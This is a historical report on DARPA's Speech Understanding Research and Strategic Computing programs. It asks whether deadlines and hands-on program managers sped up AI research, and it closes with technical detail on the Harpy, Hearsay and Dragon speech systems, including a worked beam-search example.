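# Two DARPA AI Programs and Their Schedules: Speech Understanding Research (1971–1976) and Strategic Computing (1983–1993)

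## The two programs and the claim they are used to test

In 1971 and again in 1983, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out to produce artificial intelligence by a set date. Speech Understanding Research (SUR, 1971–1976) gave its contractors five years to build a machine that could understand spoken sentences. Strategic Computing (SC), announced in 1983 as the Strategic Computing Initiative, gave a much larger group ten years to bring machine intelligence to military vehicles, aircraft cockpits and naval command posts. Together, the programs can be used to test the common belief that research produces results sooner when it has a stated goal, a deadline and a manager who controls the money.

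### DARPA, IPTO and the program manager

President Eisenhower created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and it went by the name ARPA until 1972. Its first job was restraint. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the main history of the later program, describe armed services that were duplicating one another's missiles and, in the Army's case, proposing a base on the moon. During the 1960s the job turned around. DARPA began looking for promising technology, paying for it up to a proof of concept, and then trying to hand it to a military user or a company that would carry it further. People at DARPA call that handover "transition." (DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's book and withdrew its support before they had finished. They never got full access to the agency's files, and relied heavily on interviews and on papers from former employees'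 attics and basements.)

The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) was the part of DARPA that funded computing and AI. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set it up in 1962, and it soon became a main source of money for computer research in the United States. Its tiny staff consisted of a director, a few program managers, an administrator and one or two secretaries. In its first decade, it asked little of the researchers it funded. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled telling the agency "in sort of general terms" what the money was for, then spending it as he and his colleagues thought right.

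A program manager is the DARPA official who designs a program, picks the contractors and can end their funding. Many of IPTO's program managers came from the research community and returned to it after a few years. In the 1960s and 1970s, a manager could telephone a researcher, talk over an idea and all but approve the proposal before it arrived. IPTO answered in weeks, sometimes days, while other agencies might take months or years. Managers competed with one another for budget and prided themselves on cutting off work that wasn't making progress.

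By the time SC was under way, program managers no longer had the same powers as they had during SUR. A 1984 law required federal agencies to open their contracts to full competition and limited contact between procurement officers and likely bidders. Paul Losleben, who ran SC's infrastructure work, said he had twice his old budget but was accomplishing less, because he had lost the freedom to shape the program with the researchers.

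### Mission-oriented management and research lag

Mission-oriented management means running research toward a stated use, with targets, dates and a manager who steers the work. IPTO's early management was much looser and tightened only under outside pressure. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" military utility. Congress soon repealed the amendment, but the department kept the new practices.

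George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, pushed the agency further toward being a "mission agency" like NASA, one whose research served its own responsibilities. He mocked DARPA as "NSF West," after the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic science. He asked six questions of every proposal, including what would count as success and what the milestones and "mid-term" exams would be. At the start of the 1970s, about 60 percent of IPTO's money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied. Roland and Shiman found that those shares roughly reversed during Heilmeier's tenure, which ended in 1977. SUR already had written targets and an end date four years before Heilmeier arrived, and it came up for renewal while he was director.

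Research lag is the time between a research idea or result and its routine use. It has two parts, which need to be treated separately because different people control them.

The first part runs from the idea to a working demonstration. Robert Cooper, who directed DARPA from 1981 to 1985, had seen how long that can take when he headed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, his previous government job. In January 1977 a group of engineers asked him to back a computer with many processors working at once, and he agreed within a week. The request for proposals then spent a year in the bureaucracy. In December 1979 NASA awarded the contract to build the machine, which was delivered in May 1983. Nearly half of those six years had passed before the contract was awarded, and a manager with a free hand can plausibly remove that kind of delay. The rest of the time went into engineering, where it is less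 obvious what a manager can do.

The second part runs from demonstration to use. A program manager has much less control over this part, because a military service or company with its own budget and doubts decides whether to adopt the technology. For instance, DARPA could not persuade the services to take up stealth technology after the proof of concept, and had to pay for prototypes itself. Cooper complained that the services and private firms preferred to wait until DARPA had removed all the risk. A program can therefore speed up laboratory work considerably without shortening the wait for adoption.

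### What each program promised and how it ended

Lawrence Roberts, then IPTO's director, started SUR in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. By Roberts's account, its chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, said that making a computer understand human speech was impossible. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, Newell and Licklider among them, recommended a smaller goal of 1,000 words, on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Massachusetts. After five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and Bolt, Beranek and Newman one. SRI and System Development had built another together,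 but nobody tested it. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, in the National Research Council's judgment. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to run the tests, and some of DARPA's own research managers concluded that the program had failed. DARPA closed it without funding the second five years that Roberts had intended. Accounts of the reason differ. Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier cut speech funding because the research missed its benchmarks, while Licklider said that SUR met its main objectives but had no conspicuously good device to show for it.

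SC began with Robert Kahn, who became IPTO's director in 1979 and thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances. Cooper won support for the idea in Washington, helped by Japan's announcement in October 1981 of a ten-year "Fifth Generation" program to build intelligent computers. In its plan for the program, *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA undertook to create a broad line of machine intelligence technology "during the coming decade" and to demonstrate it in three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a battle management system for Navy carrier groups. The planners linked the timetables so that the applications would require machine vision, speech and expert systems (programs that apply if-then rules written down from human specialists) at set points, and those technologies would require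 faster computers at set points. DARPA committed some 60 percent of the money to industry, much of it to established defense contractors, while universities such as Carnegie Mellon and MIT did much of the research. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, budget cuts followed, and by the end of the decade DARPA was directing its computing money toward fast numerical machines. SC met some of its 1983 targets but did not achieve the machine intelligence at the center of the plan. It ended on 30 June 1993, almost unnoticed according to Roland and Shiman.

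SC was much larger than SUR. Roberts committed $3 million a year to SUR for five years, or $15 million in total, though actual spending may have differed. The figure for SC is $1,000,417,775.68, about 67 times as much before adjusting for inflation, but it is less certain than its precision suggests. Roland calculated it by adding up two undated sets of DARPA accounts, one for about $41.8 million and the other for about $958.6 million, which he obtained in 1998 through a Freedom of Information Act request. He and Shiman could not tell whether the entries were obligations or money actually spent. They also heard that funds for secret programs had passed through the SC budget in both directions, though a former IPTO official estimated that the two flows about canceled out.

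Strategic Computing also received less money than planned. DARPA had estimated the first five years at about $600 million, with firm figures only for the first three: $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. The program received $49.1 million in the first year, close to plan, but $62.9 million in the second, about a third less than the planners had counted on when they drew up the timetable.

| Date | Event |
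|---|---|
| 1971 | Roberts starts SUR; his advisers recommend its targets |
| 1975 | Heilmeier becomes director of DARPA |
| 1976 | SUR's five years end with demonstrations; DARPA funds no second phase |
| October 1981 | Japan announces the Fifth Generation program; Kahn takes his proposal to Cooper that fall |
| 28 October 1983 | DARPA completes the SC plan |
| 1984 | SC has its first full year of funding; DARPA resumes large-scale speech research as part of it |
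| 1985 | Cooper and Kahn leave DARPA |
| 1986–1987 | Budget cuts reach SC |
| 1991 | DARPA divides its computing office in two, one half for software and one for hardware |
| 30 June 1993 | SC ends |

### The claim, and three meanings of "on schedule"

This report tests the claim that mission-oriented management reliably shortens research lags. Similar views were common around DARPA. Supporters of Strategic Computing told Roland and Shiman that the agency's computing offices spent public money more wisely, and got more for it, than NASA, the National Science Foundation or Japan's Fifth Generation program. In the late 1980s, some people called for a civilian DARPA that would do for American industry what the original had done for the military.

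The dispute is over the word "reliably." Nearly everyone would agree that a strong manager with a clear goal has sometimes, but not always, sped things up. Whoever decides how to run the next program needs to know how often the method works, and a list of successes can't show that. Roland and Shiman put DARPA's failure rate at perhaps 85 percent, which is no disgrace for an agency that deliberately takes on projects unlikely to succeed. Such an agency can be well worth its budget even though the scheduled completion date of any one program is a poor guide to when, or whether, it will succeed.

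Its successes also have to be checked individually before they count as evidence for the claim. IPTO's most famous success, the ARPANET computer network that preceded the Internet, fits the claim poorly. IPTO built it because the technology looked promising, and the military services took an interest only after it had begun to produce useful results. The word "shortens" implies a comparison with how long the same work would have taken under some other arrangement, and nobody observed that for either speech understanding or SC.

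"On schedule" is slippery too. People who disagree about these programs often have different things in mind, and three of them are worth keeping apart:

1. The targets test: the program met its written targets by the date.
2. The system test: the system that the sponsors had promised worked by the date.
3. The use test: the system was in routine use by the date.

The date is 1976 for SUR and 1993 for SC, although the SC plan also had earlier milestones. A program can pass the targets test and still disappoint its sponsors, because the result depends partly on who wrote the targets and how cautious they were. For SUR, Roberts asked for a system that could handle 10,000 words and any speaker, but his advisers set the targets at 1,000 words and a limited set of speakers. The system test is closer to what a sponsor or a member of Congress thinks they are paying for, but it requires judgment about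 what was promised and what counts as working.

The use test is the hardest to pass, since it covers both parts of the research lag and depends on buyers outside the program manager's control. It may also be unfair to SUR, because Roberts had planned five more years of work after the first five and can hardly have expected people to use the system daily by 1976.

SUR passes the targets test because of Harpy's results, but it fails the use test because none of its systems went into routine use. Whether the program was late at all is therefore in dispute.

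## Three readings of the record

People who agree on what SUR and SC produced disagree about why. Some credit deadlines and hands-on managers for whatever went right. Others think the state of the science determined the pace of progress, and that no manager could have changed it much. A third group thinks DARPA managed the work badly, especially on SC, and that steadier management could have produced more. Roland and Shiman give evidence that the science wasn't ready and that the managers failed, and they partly accept both explanations.

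### Deadlines and hands-on managers work

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) try to identify what DARPA does differently from other research funders and where its method is suitable. They call this method the "ARPA model" and base it on DARPA and ARPA-E, an energy research agency that Congress patterned on DARPA.

The model starts with flexible administration. DARPA reports to the top of its department, has few layers of management, and can hire program managers outside the civil service rules for terms of three to five years. Special contracting powers let a manager get millions of dollars to a researcher practically overnight.

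Each manager then has authority over a whole program. He or she looks for a technical gap nobody else is filling, talks to researchers and likely users, and often sets a numerical target. When ARPA-E started a program on electricity storage in 2010, for example, it would fund only proposals that projected a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The manager also picks the projects. Many research funders rank proposals by the scores of outside reviewers, who tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas. At ARPA-E the scores are only advisory, and about half of the projects it funded from 2009 to 2015 would have been rejected under a strict ranking.

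The manager stays involved after funding a project. Researchers report every quarter, and the manager can change milestones, move deadlines, raise a budget or stop a project. ARPA-E's managers tended to give more money to projects with good ratings, and they were far more likely to end those that missed major milestones. Azoulay and colleagues suspected that all these practices work best together, though nobody had yet tested the idea. For instance, a manager who backs risky proposals on personal judgment may do badly without the power to intervene when projects go wrong.

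They recommend the model only for some research. It needs a mission that managers can break down into measurable goals. It suits technology that already exists in some form but has a lot of room to improve. Such technology is near the bottom of an "S-curve," a graph of performance against research effort that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The model also belongs in what they call an inefficient innovation system, where the ordinary path from invention to market works badly and private firms leave promising work undone. They give defense and energy as examples.

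In 1971, connected speech, meaning whole sentences spoken without pauses between the words, fit this description well. Researchers had almost no experience with it, yet Roberts's advisers could define success in numbers. SC fits less well. Some of its components were young technologies with measurable goals, but no one could measure "machine intelligence." Azoulay and colleagues exclude the National Institutes of Health's program to understand the human brain on much the same grounds. A defender of the ARPA model could therefore set SC aside as a misuse of it. That defense is weakened by the fact that DARPA chose the goal using the freedom that the model's advocates recommend.

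Cooper made the practical case for dates while he was running DARPA. In September 1982 Kahn gave him a proposal for a six-year program in microelectronics, computer design and AI. The program would cost $648 million to $730 million and leave most military applications to a later program. Cooper tried the idea out on members of Congress and their aides, who liked it but told him he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal.

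Cooper also had objections. As Roland and Shiman reconstruct his thinking, anyone asking for that much money should be able to say what the country would get for it, what $700 million would buy that $600 million would not, and how people would know whether the work had succeeded. It wasn't enough to say that a robotic assistant for pilots would be possible someday, so Cooper promised applications by target dates, with milestones to show whether the program was on course.

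In this approach, called "demand pull", a chosen application determines what research is done. The Good Science Project, a group that works on how governments fund research, stresses in a case study that Cooper wanted to use the applications to direct IPTO's spending as well as to impress Congress.

The best evidence for deadlines in either program comes from SUR. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, whose group at Carnegie Mellon built Harpy, called the effort one of the few examples in AI of a five-year prediction "realized on time and within budget." He had an obvious interest in that verdict, and his explanation of the success gives the deadline little credit. Reddy counted 10 to 15 design decisions in a speech system, each with 3 to 10 workable options, and estimated between a million and 100 million possible designs. Because the choices affected one another,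 his group could judge them only inside a complete system. So it built several systems that it expected to throw away, deliberately neglecting some parts of each to learn about the rest. A believer in deadlines might reply that a fixed date and fixed goals pushed the group to build whole systems instead of perfecting the parts, but Reddy doesn't say so.

A stronger example, from outside computing, is the first stealth aircraft, which Cheney and Van Atta describe in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. In 1974 a Pentagon official suggested to DARPA a combat plane that radar could hardly detect. DARPA asked aircraft companies for designs, and by the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible ones. Heilmeier refused to go further without the backing of the Air Force, which saw little value in the idea. The Pentagon's research chief won it over by agreeing not to take the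 money from existing Air Force programs, particularly the F-16 fighter. Lockheed's test aircraft flew successfully in 1977. The Air Force then set a four-year deadline for operational planes, skipped the usual prototype stage, and took delivery of the first F-117A in 1981.

That is seven years from suggestion to delivered aircraft. New military systems normally take 15 or 20 years to reach the field, according to John Alic's *Computer technology* (2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book. In Cheney and Van Atta's account, the Air Force resisted before the test flights and senior civilians overcame that resistance, whereas in Roland and Shiman's the services held back even after the proof of concept. The case is limited as evidence for deadlines, because engineers had already used some of the techniques on secret reconnaissance aircraft. The program therefore began with more to build on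 than SC's vision or language researchers had.

General evidence for close management is thinner. Azoulay and colleagues concede that the ARPA model has still not been properly evaluated, partly because a single success can make up for many failures. They also cite a study with evidence against close management, which found that biomedical scientists with grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who may change direction as they please, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants tied them to set aims. DARPA also kept changing its management style after Heilmeier. In the 1990s it again relied on picking the right people, and it returned to strict milestones under Tony Tether, its director from 2001. Its overall reputation is therefore weak evidence about milestones in particular.

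If deadlines and active managers shorten the work, projects that have them should reach a demonstration sooner than similar projects that don't. Within SC, the technologies most closely tied to an application should have advanced fastest, and they should have slowed when managers supervised them less closely.

### The state of the science sets the pace

Kahn wanted the same money as Cooper but distrusted the promises that came with it. He hoped to pay for what DARPA called the "technology base," the general-purpose chips, computers and AI methods from which people could later build applications. He was sure useful applications would follow, but he would not say which ones or when. This approach, in which results suggest the applications, is called "technology push." Kahn liked to compare demanding specific applications to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they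 would find. He and his colleagues thought Cooper was importing the methods of NASA's moon program, whose managers could start from a fixed goal and work out what they would need by when.

Kahn was willing to make numerical forecasts. In May 1983, under pressure from Cooper, he wrote a fuller proposal with bold, dated forecasts for hardware. He predicted that computers for signal processing would go from at most 50 million operations a second in 1983 to a billion in 1986 and a trillion in 1990. He set performance goals for AI but attached no dates to them. This difference fits his argument, since chip and computer designers had a trend to extrapolate and researchers in vision or language had much less of one.

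Cooper still thought the proposal would not sell. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox, rewrite it with a small team. Their version reversed Kahn's logic by letting the applications dictate everything beneath them. Kahn found the result "inflammatory." He agreed to supply the missing time lines on condition that the document carry no author's name. He got them by asking experts, most of them from the community DARPA already funded, how far their fields could go in five or ten years with enough money.

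Roland and Shiman see a dilemma in the finished plan. Engineers had to begin designing a robot vehicle or a cockpit assistant before the necessary technology existed. If they could count on that technology to arrive by the promised date, the research behind it can't have been very challenging. If they couldn't, they would have to use what they could already buy, and the applications would become ordinary engineering projects. According to a July 1983 draft, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs," which nobody can schedule.

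Jacob Schwartz turned this kind of doubt into policy. A mathematician from New York University, he ran DARPA's main computing office, the successor to IPTO, from 1987 to 1989. He compared SC to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles toward it regardless of the currents. He preferred to surf, which meant watching for technologies whose progress was already accelerating and spending DARPA's money where it would have the most effect.

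An IBM official had told Schwartz that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese work on mainframe computers. Schwartz thought government programs were "a drop in the bucket" by comparison. He also said, "If you don't have the idea, you can't create it by a crash program." China's emperors, he pointed out, could hire the best doctors in the world and still lose their children to diseases that nobody understood.

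Schwartz visited DARPA's contractors and made the AI researchers among them justify their funding. At Carnegie Mellon, Newell and Reddy led a half-hour briefing on three years of measured progress in speech, language and navigation, and Schwartz told them that he saw no new ideas. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He raised spending on speech, where researchers were making progress on standard tests, and began funding work on neural networks. But he most wanted to back parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once.

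Schwartz was hardly a neutral judge of which technologies were about to advance, because he had worked out the key concept behind a parallel computer at his own university. Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI program managers, fought the cuts with a list of more than eighty AI systems in operation or at the prototype stage. Craig Fields, who had backed Schwartz and later became DARPA's director, eventually restored much of the money for basic AI research.

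Surfing also meant that Schwartz withdrew resources from lagging components, even ones that SC's applications could not do without. The historian Thomas Hughes uses the term "reverse salient" for a lagging component that holds back a whole technical system. Engineers usually respond to one by putting more resources into it.

In their conclusion, Roland and Shiman explain why the usual response might not have helped. Apollo's managers could help a lagging part catch up because every part of the spacecraft either existed or was achievable. SC's managers were trying to connect components that did not exist. The historians write that such components "want invention" and that no plan can connect them in advance. They judge Kahn's view of applications more realistic in retrospect than Cooper's, and they find it "hard to see" how SC might have succeeded.

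Gwern Branwen goes further in *ARPA and SCI*, a 2018 review of their book. Branwen thinks that the people in charge had little to do with the failures, and compares the changes of manager at DARPA to "shooting a dead horse." Reorganizing and renaming offices does not stop a robot from running into trees. Gallium arsenide is a good test of the argument. SC's planners hoped it would replace silicon in fast chips, but DARPA handed the work to the missile defense program in 1984, and a critic could blame the transfer for what followed. Yet the chip industry has since had decades, and every commercial reason, to find a replacement for silicon, and gallium arsenide still occupies a small niche. Computers, meanwhile, became as fast as SC's planners had hoped and then much faster, but the expert systems of the 1980s could not have used the extra speed.

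On this view, DARPA can still usefully exploit technologies that have just matured and fill gaps that others have missed. But its budget is too small, compared with the world's total research spending, to make a technology work before it is ready.

The argument's weakness is that people mostly recognize ripeness afterward. Kahn knew computing as well as almost anyone, and in 1983 he thought AI was ripe. Saying that it failed because it was unripe explains nothing without separate evidence of ripeness. The gallium arsenide case avoids this problem because many organizations under many managers tried and got the same result. Japan's Fifth Generation program may be another such case. Branwen notes that most Western assessments count it as a failure or at least as unproductive.

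Some research can follow a timetable. Strategic Computing's planners built future gains in computing power into their designs, and the Good Science Project finds that progress matched their high expectations.

If the science sets the pace, results should differ by field. Speech research could succeed while vision research failed under the same agency and the same kind of deadline. Everyone else working on the failed problems should also have failed until a new method or much cheaper computing became available.

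### DARPA could have run the programs better

Critics of DARPA's management can also cite Roland and Shiman, who conclude that the agency ran SC "erratically." They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which fully succeeded or lasted long.

The trouble started with the 1983 plan, which contained two diagrams of the program. One was Kahn's pyramid, with chips at the bottom, then computers, then AI, and applications on top. The other was Cooper's time line, which ran from research to finished applications by set dates. Roland and Shiman consider the two incompatible. A manager who believed in the pyramid would follow the most promising results, while one who believed in the time line would fund whatever the next application lacked. Neither diagram showed how results from one level would reach the people who needed them at another. Kahn had ideas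 about this, but he left DARPA without turning them into a scheme that anyone else could use.

Later managers tried to fill the gap. Ronald Ohlander, who ran the AI work, wanted a single contractor to combine the AI components and then help install them in the applications. He left before finishing the scheme, and his successors did not pursue it consistently. Saul Amarel, Schwartz's predecessor, merged the computing office with the one that ran the applications, which should have helped. But he also regrouped the projects under new headings, which cut some of the connections that Ohlander's scheme relied on. Schwartz then dismissed the idea that anyone could orchestrate something as complex as machine intelligence.

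Stephen Squires, who managed the work on parallel computers, developed a method and stuck to it. He gave new ideas small budgets and increased them as designs proved scalable. He also preferred to change one component of a system at a time, so that he could tell what had caused an improvement. Roland and Shiman call his approach arguably the most successful of all, and several of his machines reached paying customers. People who blame DARPA's management can cite him as proof that good management was possible. But he got his results by pursuing what the technology made possible and giving up on machine intelligence, as people who think the science sets the pace would have advised.

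The Good Science Project identifies a more specific fault. The team working on the Air Force's pilot's associate expected to need a computer about ten times as powerful as those available and a speech system that could understand at least 50 words or so over cockpit noise. Cooper's plan relied on demand pull from applications like this one, but other program managers controlled the research on both technologies, and the application's managers had no direct power over its priorities.

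The applications also began at about the same time as the research they depended on. Cooper had sold SC to Congress on its applications, and waiting several years to start them was politically impossible. A different arrangement could at least have fixed the problem of authority. The harm it did here is less clear, since the same case study reports that the research on computers and speech went largely to plan.

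Alic also criticizes how DARPA chose its research. The agency said it backed gallium arsenide because chips made from it could survive the radiation from a nuclear blast. Alic says most observers believed DARPA chose it because the Pentagon had given a different program a near-monopoly on silicon chip research. If they were right, gallium arsenide can support both sides of the argument, because the material disappointed everyone who tried it and DARPA chose it for bureaucratic reasons.

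Yet Alic doesn't blame the managers for the outcome. He writes that SC's changes of direction brought "waste motion," but that what the program would have achieved if DARPA had kept closer to its original structure and goals is an "unanswerable question." He also thinks it misleading to call SC a failure. There are few good measures for a program with so many different aims, and in 2003 it was too early to look for many of its results in military equipment.

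Neither Alic nor Roland and Shiman claim that better managers would have built the machine intelligence described in the 1983 plan. It is easier to argue that, with one agreed plan and one person in charge of it, DARPA could have got more of the applications working with the methods it had. Critics of DARPA's management have less to criticize in SUR. They can say that DARPA should have settled how to run the final tests, and that it lost momentum by refusing to fund the second five years.

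If poor management was the main problem, the failures should cluster where one group's work had to fit with another's. Components would pass their own tests and then fail to work together. Other organizations should also have been able to solve the same problems around the same time with existing methods.

### Where the readings part

Four questions divide these views.

1. Did the programs meet their targets? Believers in deadlines need the answer to be mostly yes. For SUR they have Reddy's word, against that of some of DARPA's own research managers. SC is harder to score because its dates began as estimates from researchers who hoped for funding, and Cooper then used them to sell the program to Congress. A missed date may reveal an inflated promise and say little about how fast the work went.

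2. Was the missing ingredient science or coordination? Roland and Shiman say in the same chapter that SC failed "for want of connection" and that its components still needed inventing. Those are different diagnoses with different remedies. One way to choose between them is to take each component that fell short and ask whether anybody, anywhere, could have supplied a working one at the time.

3. Did later uses come sooner because of the programs? Machines that recognize speech and cars that drive themselves did eventually arrive, and some of the research behind them goes back to DARPA's money. Branwen, for one, calls SC's vehicles direct ancestors of the DARPA robot-car contests that set off the later boom in self-driving cars. But an ancestor isn't necessarily an accelerator. Someone who thinks that the science sets the pace would expect other people to have got there at about the same time,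 once computers were fast enough.

4. How much can two cases prove? They can refute a claim that deadlines always work, but they can't show how often deadlines do. Cheney and Van Atta warn that well-known DARPA programs may differ systematically from obscure ones, since the agency publicizes its successes more than its failures. SUR and SC are well known partly as disappointments, so in their case the bias may run the other way.

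## Whether the speech program met its 1971 targets

Harpy, one of Carnegie Mellon's two final systems, met almost all of the targets DARPA's advisers set in 1971, and its builders demonstrated it on time, in September 1976. No other system in the program clearly did so. How much credit Harpy deserves depends on how hard its task was, and the advisers had let the contractors decide much of that.

### What the study group asked for

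A group of nine advisers chaired by Newell wrote the targets. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history that reprints parts of the group's report, lists Reddy of Carnegie Mellon and Bill Woods of Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) among the members. Some of the advisers therefore later had to meet targets they had helped write.

The group first considered a 10,000-word system, the size Roberts wanted, that would work over a telephone line by 1973, but concluded that three years was not enough time. It thought an easier system, with 1,000 words and a good microphone instead of a telephone, had a reasonable chance of success in five years. It called this system a research prototype.

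*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the final targets. The term "highly artificial syntax" meant that users could speak only the sentences that a fixed grammar allowed. Semantic error is the share of sentences to which a system gives the wrong meaning, even if it gets some words right. Carnegie Mellon counted a sentence as correct if it produced the same database query as a perfect transcript would have. So a program could mistake "these" for "those" and still be marked correct if the query was the same.

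The speed target let the system take a few times as long to process a sentence as the speaker had taken to say it, assuming a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS). Reddy interpreted this as about 300 million instructions per second of speech (300 MIPSS).

| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Connected speech | Whole sentences, no pauses between words | Yes |
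| Many cooperative speakers of General American | Three men and two women | Arguable |
| Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone | Yes |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 to 30 training sentences from each | Arguable |
| 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words, not selected to sound distinct | Yes |
| Highly artificial syntax, highly constrained task | Fixed grammar for retrieving computer science abstracts | Yes |
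| Graceful interaction | No score in the main comparison of the systems | Unclear |
| Under 10% semantic error | 5% | Yes |
| A few times real time at 100 MIPS (about 300 MIPSS) | 28 MIPSS | Yes |
| Demonstration in 1976 | September 1976 | Yes |

The result on errors is fairly reliable. Harpy's test had 184 sentences, so its 5 percent error rate means about nine mistakes. If the sentences were independent trials, the true error rate would probably lie between 2 and 9 percent, which is under the limit. But all 184 sentences came from the same five people, and Harpy might have done noticeably better or worse with another five.

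Harpy met the speed target only when its running time was converted to that of a 100-MIPS computer, a fair comparison because the study group had specified such a machine. The computer Carnegie Mellon used in 1976 managed 0.35 MIPS, according to KubeDojo, and Harpy took 80 times as long as the speech itself. Test sentences for this task averaged 2.6 seconds, so a user would have waited about three and a half minutes for an answer, at an estimated cost of $5 a sentence. A 100-MIPS computer would have done the same computation in less than a third of the time needed to say the sentence.

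In some ways the test was harder than it had to be. The terminal room was moderately noisy, at more than 65 decibels, though a microphone close to the mouth would have helped. Carnegie Mellon also did not adjust the vocabulary, though the study group had allowed contractors to make slight changes, for instance to avoid words that sound alike.

The results were weakest on the targets for speakers. Five speakers are hardly "many," and KubeDojo notes that later accounts differ on whether 20 to 30 training sentences per speaker counted as "slight" or "substantial" tuning.

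### Hearsay-I and Dragon

In connected speech, each uncertain word multiplies the number of possible phrases. Erman and colleagues give the example of a listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings," which leaves four possible phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings." A recognizer has to find the best candidate without taking hours to examine the rest. Carnegie Mellon's systems differed mainly in how they did this.

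Hearsay-I, which the university demonstrated in June 1972, divided the work among separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. One module could propose a word and the others could test it. They shared results through a common data store called a blackboard, and the program always extended the most promising partial sentence first. In one of its tasks, chess, the meaning module used the position on the board to reject readings that made no sense.

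Over a wide range of tasks, Hearsay-I got 69 percent of sentences and 45 percent of words wrong. On chess, for which its builders had trained it carefully, it got only 21 percent of sentences and 7 percent of words wrong. The choice of task could thus more than triple a program's error rate. Reddy later thought even this early design would have been good enough to meet the 1971 targets if his group had known as much about the sounds of speech in 1972 as it did in 1977.

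James Baker, a graduate student, took a different approach in Dragon, which the group demonstrated in April 1974. He put all the program's information about sounds, words and grammar into a single network, prepared in advance. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one allowed sentence. The probability of each step depended only on the current position in the network, which makes the network a Markov model.

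Dragon searched all the paths in parallel. This took less computation than it might seem, because two paths often reached the same point in the network at the same moment. Whatever came next would affect both scores equally, so the program could keep the better path and discard the other. This technique, called dynamic programming, guaranteed that Dragon would find the path that best matched the sounds. The best match could still be the wrong sentence, but never because Dragon had discarded the right one too early.

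Dragon's sentence error rate over a wide variety of tasks was 51 percent, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I. But Dragon had to update its whole network at every step, which made it 5 to 10 times slower than Hearsay-I, according to Reddy.

### Hearsay-II and its blackboard

Hearsay-II was the group's largest project in the last three years of the program. Its designers kept the blackboard and divided the work among about a dozen independent programs, which they called knowledge sources. Each had a condition and an action. When a certain kind of entry appeared on the blackboard, the knowledge source could add an entry or change an existing one. The entries ranged from short segments of sound to syllables, words, and whole phrases. Each entry had a position in time and a rating from 0 to 100.

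Erman and colleagues trace how the system processed a 2.25-second spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One knowledge source cut the sound into segments and compared each with 98 stored templates. Another grouped the segments into likely types of syllable. A third looked up words containing those types, typically finding about 50 candidates per syllable out of 1,011 words. Other knowledge sources joined neighboring candidates into short sequences and checked them against the grammar. They then extended the best sequences in both directions, predicting which words could come before or after and comparing each with the sound.

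The lists of candidate words contained only about 75 percent of the words that people had said, and the right word usually ranked fourth or fifth among about 20 competing words. To compensate, the designers began the search for a full sentence from sequences of several words, which were much more reliable than single words. They also wrote a scheduler that estimated how useful each possible action would be and carried out the most promising one first. In one experiment, the scheduler reduced the share of sentences the program got wrong from 48 percent to 29 percent and cut the processing time by more than half.

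This design made it easy to add or remove a kind of knowledge, which is useful when nobody knows which kinds will matter. It was also slow. Reddy reported that Hearsay-II ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy. Hearsay-II's builders were still rearranging its parts in August 1976.

### Harpy's network and beam search

Bruce Lowerre, another graduate student, did most of the work on Harpy, with Reddy. They identified the design choices that had helped Hearsay-I and Dragon and combined them. They took the single network from Dragon but left out its probabilities for each step. They also gave up the guarantee of finding the best path to make Harpy much faster.

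A separate program built Harpy's network before the system was used to recognize speech. It turned the grammar into a map of which words could follow which, then replaced each word with a small diagram of its possible pronunciations. It also applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes partly automatic methods for learning the pronunciations and sound templates from recordings. The finished network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to build. Harpy recognized a sentence by finding the path through the network that best matched the sound.

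Lowerre and Reddy found the best-matching path with a method now known as beam search. The program moves through the sentence from left to right, keeping a running total of how badly each path has matched so far. At each step it finds the best total and drops every path whose total is worse by more than a fixed amount, called the beam width.

Suppose somebody says "list those articles" and the beam width is 4. The example below uses made-up penalties, where lower is better, and moves one word at a time, though Harpy used much shorter segments of sound.

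| Step | Path | Total penalty | Limit (best + 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is | 3 | 7 | Kept |
| 1 | list | 5 | 7 | Kept |
| 1 | quote | 12 | 7 | Dropped |
| 2 | list those | 5 + 2 = 7 | 11 | Kept |
| 2 | list these | 5 + 4 = 9 | 11 | Kept |
| 2 | is there | 3 + 9 = 12 | 11 | Dropped |
| 3 | list those articles | 7 + 2 = 9 | 13 | Best path |
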